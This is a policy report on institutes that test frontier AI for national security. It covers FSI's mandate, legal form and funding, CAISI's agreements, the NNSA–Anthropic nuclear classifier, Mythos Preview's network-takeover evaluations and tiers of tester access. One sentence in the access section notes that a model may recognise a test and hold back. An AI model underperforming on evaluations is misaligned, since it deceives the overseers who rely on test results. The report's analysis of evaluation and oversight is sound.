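# National security institutes for frontier AI: mandates, third-party assessments and wargames

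## Why AI companies and security agencies use go-betweens

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Defence and intelligence agencies want to use these models and worry about what hostile states and criminals might do with them, but know only part of what the models can do. A small group of nonprofit and quasi-governmental institutes works between the companies and the agencies. Their staff test models, run exercises about AI crises, host closed meetings and brief officials. The Center for AI Safety announced one of the newest, the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) in Washington, in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), which describes the role as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the officials who buy and run their systems.

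Security agencies had less need of go-betweens for older military technologies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Department of Defense was heavily involved in developing the internet, microprocessors and nuclear weapons, whereas private firms have driven frontier AI, mostly for commercial reasons. The government therefore starts at a disadvantage, and many of the people who understand the technology best work outside it.

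### What each side knows

*After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino, says that frontier AI companies typically use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. Outside testing of those internal models is voluntary and uneven, and the companies' testing agreements with the US government appear to cover only models meant for release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency NIST, the national standards agency. Those models may have been awaiting release, which would be consistent with the agreements' apparent limits. It is less clear whether officials ever see a model that its developer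 does not plan to release.

Companies also hold the full record of their own tests, their users' conversations, and information about weaknesses in their own security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, put the industry's defences in June 2026 at roughly level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means they were good enough against criminal gangs and insiders but not against a well-resourced state. It also described a reported breach that April, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach an Anthropic model on the day the company announced its restricted release. Companies have obvious reasons to keep such information quiet, even though counter-intelligence officers would want it.

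The government has threat intelligence, meaning information about which hostile groups are active, what they want and how they operate. Rosen and Covino regard the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, as the natural place to collect the classified part. Some companies gather threat intelligence too. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026), a vice president at Google, told a House subcommittee about the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers to protect Google and its customers.

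Governments come closer to a monopoly on weapons knowledge. In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the fellowship organisation Horizon singles out three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) for their classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company engineer usually cannot tell whether a model's answer about a warhead component is correct and therefore dangerous. Agencies also know which networks a model would run on, with what data and under what time pressure, and how many mistakes the people relying on it could tolerate.

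The best-documented attempt to combine the two kinds of knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The two sides then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic recalls in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that the technical work was easier than reconciling the NNSA's need to protect its secrets with Anthropic's need to protect its users' data.

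Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

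Together, those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. Nuclear conversations of any sort are rare in real traffic, so the accuracy figure does not apply there. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real users, it raised false alarms on conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together had to clear them. Anthropic judged the classifier a success, and it may well be one. But the NNSA had checked labels on invented conversations, and all the published evidence about real ones comes from Anthropic.

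### Secrets, clearances and contracts

Classification is a government's system for marking information as secret and limiting who may see it. The United States has three levels under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Information is Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Presidents have typically used such orders to decide who may classify information, who may see it and when it becomes public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

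A finding from AI testing can therefore be secret even when the model is not. Testers who confirm that a commercial chatbot has produced a correct weapons detail may be unable to tell the chatbot's maker which detail it was.

A security clearance is government permission for a person to see information up to a given level, granted after a background investigation. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) examines how agencies could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It lists clearances among four critical barriers, partly because such work often requires clearances that only US citizens can get. Even expedited hiring routes routinely took three to six months. AI companies employ many foreigners, so the person who knows a model best may be ineligible for the briefing about it. According to reporting cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials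 had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement procedures (how they decide what they need, choose suppliers and write contracts) so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. He also told them to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company could disable a model on which a mission depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

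All this means that an AI company risks losing business by being candid, because when it reports a flaw to the Pentagon, it is telling a customer. The government may still want to learn from companies it no longer wants to buy from, and the memorandum lets agency heads grant waivers of up to a year for certain dealings with companies that would otherwise lose their contracts. Its examples include testing arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence.

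### Testing for danger and testing for usefulness

Testing a model for danger is different from testing it for military usefulness. In a test for danger, testers look for the worst that a determined person could do with the model. They give it tools, time and repeated attempts, and they often work on a special version. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. In a test for military usefulness, testers check whether the model does a particular job dependably, in the version that soldiers or analysts will use. The White House memorandum describes this in terms of reliability (performing as required without failure under given conditions), robustness (holding up when conditions change) and controllability (people can monitor the system and correct it). In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*,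 the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Pentagon measure such qualities with benchmarks, which are shared tasks and scores that allow a buyer to compare models.

The same score can mean opposite things in tests of danger and tests of usefulness. A model that breaks into a network in three attempts out of ten is alarming because an attacker can try again, but a model that plans a supply convoy correctly three times out of ten is useless. The company selling the model hopes for a low score on danger and a high one on usefulness, so it has reasons to help the testers more with the usefulness tests.

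### Four kinds of go-between

Developers or prospective buyers pay commercial evaluators to test models. Four other kinds of organization do related work on different terms.

Government testing centres are the most direct go-betweens. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, gave CAISI the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of their models. The agreements of May 2026 also provide for testing in classified settings. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, has more than 100 technical staff and advertises priority access to top models.

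A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a contractor-run organisation with a long-term relationship with a US agency. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 of them, which did more than $31 billion of federally supported research in the 2024 fiscal year. One is Los Alamos, which was founded to help build the atomic bomb and now runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. An FFRDC can see government and supplier data that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, it must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency.

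FSI is an example of the third kind, the philanthropically funded nonprofit. The industry association is the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic planned to share its nuclear classifier with competitors. The forum's members in September 2025 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025).

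| Kind of body | Example | Main source of money | Difference from a commercial evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing centre | CAISI | Taxpayers | Works for the state, and can draw on other agencies' experts and secrets |
| FFRDC | Los Alamos National Laboratory | A sponsoring agency | May not use its inside access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts |
| Philanthropically funded nonprofit | FSI | Donors | Need not win the next testing contract, but has no automatic access to models or secrets |
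| Industry association | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Serves its members jointly, including any member with something to hide |

### From safety institutes to Claude Mythos Preview

Britain set up the first publicly backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, and the United States announced its own the same year. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the American institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute was already working on security in November 2024, when it brought the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, ten Energy Department laboratories and other agencies into a taskforce on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute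 Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

In 2025 the UK and US governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. On February 14 the UK government announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that its body would become the AI Security Institute, which would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said that the institute's work would not change, so the change was partly a relabelling. On June 3 Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security, and he told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new task of assessing adversaries'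 AI systems.

Who should test frontier models, and for whom, became an urgent question in spring 2026. On April 7, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. According to the later *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's main worry was that the model could turn separate flaws into working tools and combine those tools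 into a complete attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute soon ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so. It failed on a second network, modelled on industrial control systems. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A month later, according to ARY News in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer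 version completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

Horizon notes that in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, although his department had played little part in AI policy until then. Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model, but the company itself decided who would get it first. It suggested that an independent third-party body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be the best place for such work. In October, Anthropic expanded its access programme for security professionals into three tiers and moved the Glasswing participants into it.

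Anyone who relies on a go-between for this kind of work needs to know whether it has enough information to reach the right conclusions and enough independence to report them. Much of the evidence is on company servers and in classified files, and the go-between may depend on a company for access to the models or on an agency for funding.

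## Setting the mandate, legal form and funding

Much of an institute's access and independence depends on choices its founder makes before anyone tests a model: whom the institute will serve, what it may do, what legal form it will take, who will fund it and who will appoint its head. FSI is so new that some of these choices are still visible in draft.

### The Frontier Security Institute so far

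The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, announced FSI on June 2, 2026. CAIS is separate from CAISI, the government testing centre, and FSI is separate from the Center for Frontier AI Security, which dates from October 2025.

FSI's executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, spent 23 years as a Navy surface warfare officer and commanded a destroyer. He later advised the Secretary of Defense's office on China and technology security, worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and was a vice president at Exiger, a supply-chain risk company. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, was once acting Secretary of Commerce. Aaron Frank, the research director, is a computational social scientist from RAND. Susan Malandrino, who runs communications, came from the Red Cross movement.

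In July the Frontier Security Institute named 14 fellows, who advise on its assessments, wargames and briefings. James Olson and Alexander Rubin were CIA analysts, and Rubin covered Chinese technology. Todd Helmus, Rand Waltzman and N. Peter Whitehead worked at RAND. Waltzman also managed programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. JC Herz and John M. Scott III are advisers at DARPA. Gabriella Carney handled export controls on chips and AI at the Commerce Department, Joseph Mait was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, and Nicholas Wissel captained a destroyer. The other four are the wargame designer E D McGrady, the counterterrorism specialist Sara Harmouch, the public policy scholar Aaron Mannes and Dennis Murphy, a doctoral candidate who studies US–China technology competition.

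Neither the 14 short biographies nor those of the four leaders mention a job at a frontier AI company. Harris said the fellows had "sat on the other side of the table", meaning the government's side. FSI therefore starts out knowing the buyers of AI much better than the builders. That may suit a body whose readers are mostly officials, but testing models takes other skills. FSI would have to get those skills from new staff, from CAIS, whose president came from xAI, or from a partner such as the data company Scale AI.

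A preview of the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) website, stored on May 12, set out four lines of work. FSI planned to combine findings from competing AI companies, with the companies' names removed, and to build a framework with Scale AI for testing models against particular national security uses. It also planned to study how frontier AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers and to run a week-long course for federal policymakers with George Mason University. The preview's *Research* page listed publications in all four areas as "forthcoming". In July, when FSI directed readers to its launched website, it was still building out its studies and named no finished ones.

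### Whom the institute serves

The simplest choice is for an institute to serve a single client. That client can share its secrets, set priorities and act on the results, and the staff know who they are writing for. But a single client can also suppress findings it dislikes. Serving both companies and government reduces that risk. An institute that acts as a go-between arguably has to serve both, since an AI company has little reason to share secrets with a body that works only for the government, its customer.

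Frontier Security Institute's *Frequently asked questions*, also part of the May preview, listed six groups that FSI meant to serve: Congress, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, frontier AI companies, allied governments, and philanthropies interested in AI risk and American strategic advantage. Serving all of them at once is hard. Suppose that FSI tests a model for a Pentagon programme office and the model fails. The company would like to hear first, in private, so that it can fix the problem. The programme office may not want the congressional committee that oversees its budget to learn of the failure, but the committee is also a client. An allied government thinking of buying the same model would want to know too. FSI did not rank these clients in the preview.

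It also offered the two sides different things. Government would get analysis that nobody would mistake for advocacy, and companies would get "validation that the labs can stand behind". Any company will stand behind a favourable assessment, though. FSI may have meant only that its methods would be sound enough for a company to accept an unfavourable one, but that promise is much harder to keep.

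The list soon became shorter. In June FSI was to serve the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions, and the AI companies were now the other party to the discussions rather than among those it served. The July announcement listed only programme offices, congressional staff and the intelligence community as recipients of its products. This is probably an improvement, although the list still includes both Congress and the agencies it oversees.

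The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, contains a partial remedy in its rules for FFRDCs. Several agencies may sponsor the same centre, but one must agree to be the primary sponsor and manage or monitor the centre's overall use. A nonprofit could copy this by naming a primary client and publishing the terms on which it works for everyone else.

### What the institute may do

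The Frontier Security Institute (FSI) has described its job in three ways. *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, the home page of its May preview, described it as a "clearinghouse" between AI companies and the federal government. FSI described itself in June as a "translation layer" and in July as a provider of third-party assessments, closed-door analysis, wargames, meetings on neutral ground and courses.

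These roles have different requirements. A clearinghouse works only if competing companies agree to share their findings. A translator needs staff who understand both engineers and officers, but can do useful work with public information. An assessor needs staff who can test models, and access to those models.

The changes in wording deserve little weight, because the May text was a draft and already mentioned translation, independent evaluation and closed-door dialogue. The subjects have hardly changed either. In June they were the security of advanced models, how operators test and use them, and geopolitical stability. In July they were protection against theft and sabotage, confidence in fielding AI, and America's position against its adversaries. But neither announcement uses the word "clearinghouse" or mentions pooling companies' findings, which was the most ambitious part of the draft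 and the part that depended most on the companies' consent. Wargames were not among the four lines of work in May but had become a main product by July. The July description is also the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can ask to see an assessment.

A mandate can go wrong by combining assessment with promotion. In its preview *For National Security Leaders*, the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) told agencies that AI adoption and American strategic advantage were "mutually reinforcing", and offered to map how they could buy AI systems. It also promised there to stress-test claims about what models can do. Staff who believe that adoption is good for the country can still run an honest test, but they will feel a conflict when it shows that a model is not ready for use, because that result undercuts the institute's own message.

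FSI's parent, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes its work as research and advocacy, and the advocacy could make FSI's findings harder to trust. In early December 2026, the *CAIS Newsroom* carried an item headed "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company", along with news of campaigns to recruit online creators, musicians and Hollywood to press for regulation. If FSI found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, Anthropic could point to CAIS's campaigning as a sign of bias. Even if FSI's testers were entirely fair, an official reading the report would have no easy way to know.

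In its 2025 directive, the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. CAISI was also to be industry's main point of contact in the government. These tasks conflict if CAISI finds a flaw in an American model that a foreign regulator would like to cite, because publishing the flaw would help users but weaken the diplomatic case against regulation.

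There is a reasonable defence of this arrangement. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* says that the leading companies work with the centre voluntarily. If they regarded it as hostile, it might have nothing to test, so a friendly mandate may be necessary for access. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974, partly for that reason. CAISI's conflict is milder because it does not license anything.

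Britain chose a narrower purpose. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, the institute works to understand the risks of advanced AI and their solutions so that governments can keep the public safe. That description does not include defending British companies from foreign rules. Britain probably loses less by omitting this than the United States would, because most of the models the institute tests belong to American companies.

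### What it has to publish

A founder should also decide what the institute must make public, since otherwise it can quietly withhold findings that embarrass its clients. FSI planned for its fellows to publish papers, evaluations and policy memos under its name, with editorial review, but neither the preview nor the two announcements commits FSI to releasing every assessment, or even to announcing that one has taken place. Lutnick's directive to CAISI doesn't require it to publish either. NIST describes one of CAISI's teams as writing reports, briefings and memos for government readers.

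The institute could keep a public register of its assessments while keeping findings secret where necessary. Each entry would give the date, the client, the kind of test and whether the company or agency had been able to change the assessment's text. It would name the model once the model was public. Publishing everything would not work, because a detailed account of how testers got weapons information out of a model would help people who wanted to misuse it, and companies would stop sharing unreleased models with the institute.

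A count of an institute's assessments is useful even without details, because it lets anyone compare the total with the number of reports the institute has released. NIST has given such a count for CAISI's evaluations.

### The legal form

Sources describe FSI's legal status in three different ways. In the May preview, FSI called itself an "independently governed affiliate" of CAIS, which suggests a separate body with its own board. *Isaac A. Harris*, a biography published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank where Harris is a fellow, calls FSI "a CAIS organization", which could describe almost any arrangement. The biography also calls FSI a 501(c)(3), after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts. But CAIS is itself a 501(c)(3), so people might loosely apply the label to one of its departments.

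Some evidence suggests that FSI is a department of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The Federation of American Scientists' biography *Isaac A. Harris* gives his title as "Executive Director, CAIS Federal". CAIS's *Chief of Staff*, a reposted job advertisement, listed "Federal" as one of the organisation's six core areas, next to Research and Operations. But FSI has its own leaders and name, and in July it called itself an independent organisation "at" CAIS. The facts seem to fit a division of CAIS at least as well as a separate corporation. FSI may also be operating inside CAIS while its founders complete the paperwork for a separate body.

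If FSI is a division of CAIS, the CAIS board can replace FSI's director, and CAIS is the legal party to FSI's contracts. A company such as Anthropic might hesitate to give FSI confidential test results, because in law it would be giving them to CAIS. CAIS could restrict internal access to the files, but it could also lift the restriction. A separate corporation would hold its own files and have its own directors, though it would have little independence if CAIS appointed them all.

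Several records would settle the matter:

- **The corporate register** of the District of Columbia, or of whichever state FSI chose, would show whether it exists as a separate corporation.
- **The Internal Revenue Service's list of exempt organisations** would show whether FSI has its own tax number and exemption. The number on CAIS's filings is 88-1751310, and a different one for FSI would be telling.
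- **FSI's application for exemption**, if it made one, would normally include its founding documents. Charities must show their applications to members of the public who ask.
- **CAIS's annual tax return**, Form 990, has schedules for related organisations and for grants to other bodies. A separate FSI should appear there.
- **FSI's bylaws** would show who appoints and removes its directors. They are the best test of the words "independently governed".

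If CAIS's tax year follows the calendar, its 2026 return will not be due before May 2027, and it could ask for six more months. ProPublica, a news organisation, collects such returns in a public database, but it leaves out small organisations that file only an electronic postcard, according to its entry for the evaluator METR, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A missing entry for FSI would therefore prove little, especially in its first year.

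Founders with government backing can choose other legal forms, which differ considerably in how long they last and who can change them.

| Body | Legal form | How long it lasts | Who can change its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSI | Affiliate or division of a charity | As long as CAIS or another donor pays | CAIS, or FSI's own board if it has one |
| FFRDC | Contractor-run centre with an agency sponsor | Up to five years at a time | The sponsor, through the agreement |
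| CAISI | Unit of the Commerce Department | No fixed term | The Commerce Secretary and the White House |
| UK AI Security Institute | Directorate of a government department | No fixed term | British ministers |
| Section 224 institute | Pentagon-funded institute at a university or military college | Five years, renewable once | The Pentagon and the host, within the terms of the award |

An FFRDC has the most detailed rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires it to meet a special long-term research need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as well. A written sponsoring agreement sets out the relationship. The agreement runs for at most five years, and the agency must review whether it still needs the centre before extending it, according to SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-4*. Energy Department centres may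 take outside work under set conditions, but a standard clause in their contracts, reproduced in FindLaw's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*, bans them from using inside access to compete with private firms.

That clause lets an AI company show an FFRDC an unreleased model with less fear that the centre will use what it learns to become a rival. It does not protect an unwelcome finding from the sponsor, which funds the centre and decides on renewal.

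New FFRDCs are also hard to create. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Part 35* (2025) limits them, and the Pentagon has to explain a new centre's purpose to Congress and wait 60 days before spending money on it. Adding an AI group to an existing centre is quicker. A recent overhaul moved the FAR rules on these centres from section 35.017 to Subpart 35.4. According to GSA, the agency that helps run federal purchasing, the policies stayed the same and only the language became plainer. Pentagon contracting officers have had to use the new text since February 1, 2026.

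Congress created one more option in the 2026 defence authorization act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224* (2025) reproduces the text, under which the Pentagon "may establish" one or more AI institutes for defence and national security. Applicants compete on merit for a five-year award. Winners may use the money for shared data, computing power and testbeds, which are controlled settings where future users can evaluate an AI system before deploying it. The host must be either a university or college that already does research for the Pentagon or a senior military college, one of a few colleges with large officer-training programmes. A Washington nonprofit such as FSI could be a partner, but not the host.

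The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5466* (2025) was narrower when introduced in September 2025, allowing only senior military colleges to host an institute. The enacted law permits an institute but does not require one, although the office of Senator Cornyn, the Senate sponsor, announced in *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation* (2025) that the law "will establish" one. The law also provides no money, so an institute depends on the Pentagon choosing to fund it.

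An advantage of this form is that university researchers expect to publish. But section 224 does not require publication, and it favours institutes that can turn research into products for national security. The section could lead to a good testing laboratory or, just as easily, to a development programme that tests its own inventions.

### Who pays

The Frontier Security Institute (FSI) stated in May, in *The Team*, that CAIS "funds our work", but gave no amount. In *Built for the decisions that actually get made*, it concluded that it had "no commercial pressure, no political alignment, no contracting incentive". Charitable money does have this advantage, because an institute that depends on agency contracts has to think about the next contract, and one that AI companies pay takes money from the people whose products it tests.

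However, donors have their own aims and can stop giving. FSI's stated funder is also an advocacy organisation with a public position on at least one of the companies that FSI might assess. CAIS is itself funded by others. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile based on tax filings, puts its 2024 revenue at $10.2 million and reports that no single funder supplied half or more. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* counts $13.0 million in grants from nine grantmakers in 2023 and 2024, about 70% of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both can be right because the Good Ventures grants date from 2023.

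CAIS's second-largest source was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for many donors and need not reveal which of them recommended a grant. An outsider can therefore trace FSI's money through CAIS to the community foundation, but not to the donors behind it. CAIS also received $333,333 from the OpenAI Foundation in 2024, two years before FSI existed.

An institute can rely mainly on one funder, as CAISI, Britain's institute and most FFRDCs each rely on one government. The risk depends on whether the funder cares how a particular assessment turns out and what it can do about it. A five-year grant that the donor cannot withdraw is much safer than an annual grant from the same donor. The institute should also disclose whether a funder sees drafts.

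FSI's claim to have no contracting incentive may not stay true, either. In the preview, it wrote that fellows might do testing, advisory work and acquisition support for federal agencies. If the agencies pay for that help, FSI will have contracts to protect. The preview also says that fellows typically have their main jobs at universities, AI companies, defence contractors, FFRDCs or think tanks, or work as consultants. A fellow employed by a contractor could therefore advise an agency on a purchase in which the contractor has a stake. FSI could avoid this by publishing a rule that bars fellows from projects involving their employers.

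### Who appoints the head

CAIS announced FSI's creation and its first executive director, Harris, in the same press release. This is usual for new organisations and not a great concern. It matters more who could dismiss Harris if he published something CAIS disliked. FSI promised "independent leadership" in the preview but did not explain how it would work. A founder could strengthen that promise by appointing the head for a fixed term and giving the power of dismissal to a board where the main funder holds only a minority of seats.

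Ministers and cabinet secretaries have a better claim to choose the head of a government centre, because voters can hold their governments responsible. But the centre can then change with the politics around it, as CAISI has. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By the next day, CAISI's name on NIST's website had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

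The chain of command was changing too. NIST's website still listed the centre as reporting directly to the NIST director. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that about six months earlier, around the time Fall became director, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

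A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions. The move could well help, since officials may act sooner on a finding from someone who works nearby. But the three would also answer to people with a stake in the administration's AI policy, which would make it harder for them to report that the policy was failing.

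## Getting access to models and secret information

An institute needs access to a model to assess it, and may need secret information to recognise a dangerous answer. AI companies control the models, governments control the secret information, and both grant different levels of access.

### The ladder of access

A company can give a tester five increasing levels of access to a model: the public product, early access, a version with reduced safeguards, the model's reasoning and training details, and a place inside the company. The tester might, for example, want to know whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network.

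Testing the public product takes no special permission and shows what any customer could get from the version people actually use. But if the model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. The company may also close the account of anyone who keeps asking. Models that developers publish for download are easier to test, because testers can run them on their own computers and try to remove the safeguards. CAISI was able to examine models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models this way, without an agreement with the company. It concluded that DeepSeek lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

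Early access means testing a model before its launch, while its developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, and a power company can still repair its network. Refusals remain a problem, though.

Giving testers a version with reduced safeguards largely solves this problem, because they can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals or stolen it. They can then run the same tests on the protected version to measure how much the safeguards achieve.

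On the fourth rung, the tester can read the model's reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text may reveal that the model guessed, or that it recognised the test and held back, although it is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Training details can also show whether the hacking exercises were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

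Testers who work inside the company, as staff of the evaluator METR do at Anthropic, can investigate the company as well as the model. They can find out who can copy the model, which unreleased models employees already use, and whether managers acted on the last bad result.

A higher level of access to a model is not always better. An officer who wants to know whether a product will plan convoys reliably needs tests of that product, because results from a stripped-down version could mislead him. No level of model access provides government secrets.

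### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has gained access to models through voluntary agreements. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier companies.

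Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. Nextgov/FCW describes these agreements as renegotiated, whereas MeriTalk says CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's account fits NIST's announcement better, since NIST wrote that "previously announced partnerships" had changed to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. NIST did not explain what had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI gained or lost access.

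Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies. Testing after release is useful because companies update their products and users discover tricks that testers missed. NIST counts more than 40 evaluations but does not say how many took place before release, so outsiders cannot tell how many came early enough to affect a launch.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. If a government scientist types a secret fact about a weapon into a model on a company's servers, the company now has the secret. Running the model on the government's own classified computers avoids this.

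CAISI gets secret information from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of defence, intelligence and laboratory experts that its predecessor assembled in November 2024. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This lets a weapons specialist judge a model's answers while CAISI deals with the company. This division of labour is sensible, but NIST has not reported how often the specialists take part.

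The announcement clearly reaches the third rung of the ladder, because developers frequently supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards. It also mentions "information-sharing", which could include reasoning and training details or mean much less.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump added a second route to access by executive order on June 2, 2026, the day CAIS announced FSI. An earlier draft of the order would have created a mandatory 90-day pre-release review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump dropped that draft on May 21 because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead.

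In section 3 of the final order, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), he gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a voluntary process. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but did not have to give it a leading role, even though CAISI already had the testing agreements. The process has four steps:

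1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
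4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the process would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping someone make a pathogen. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

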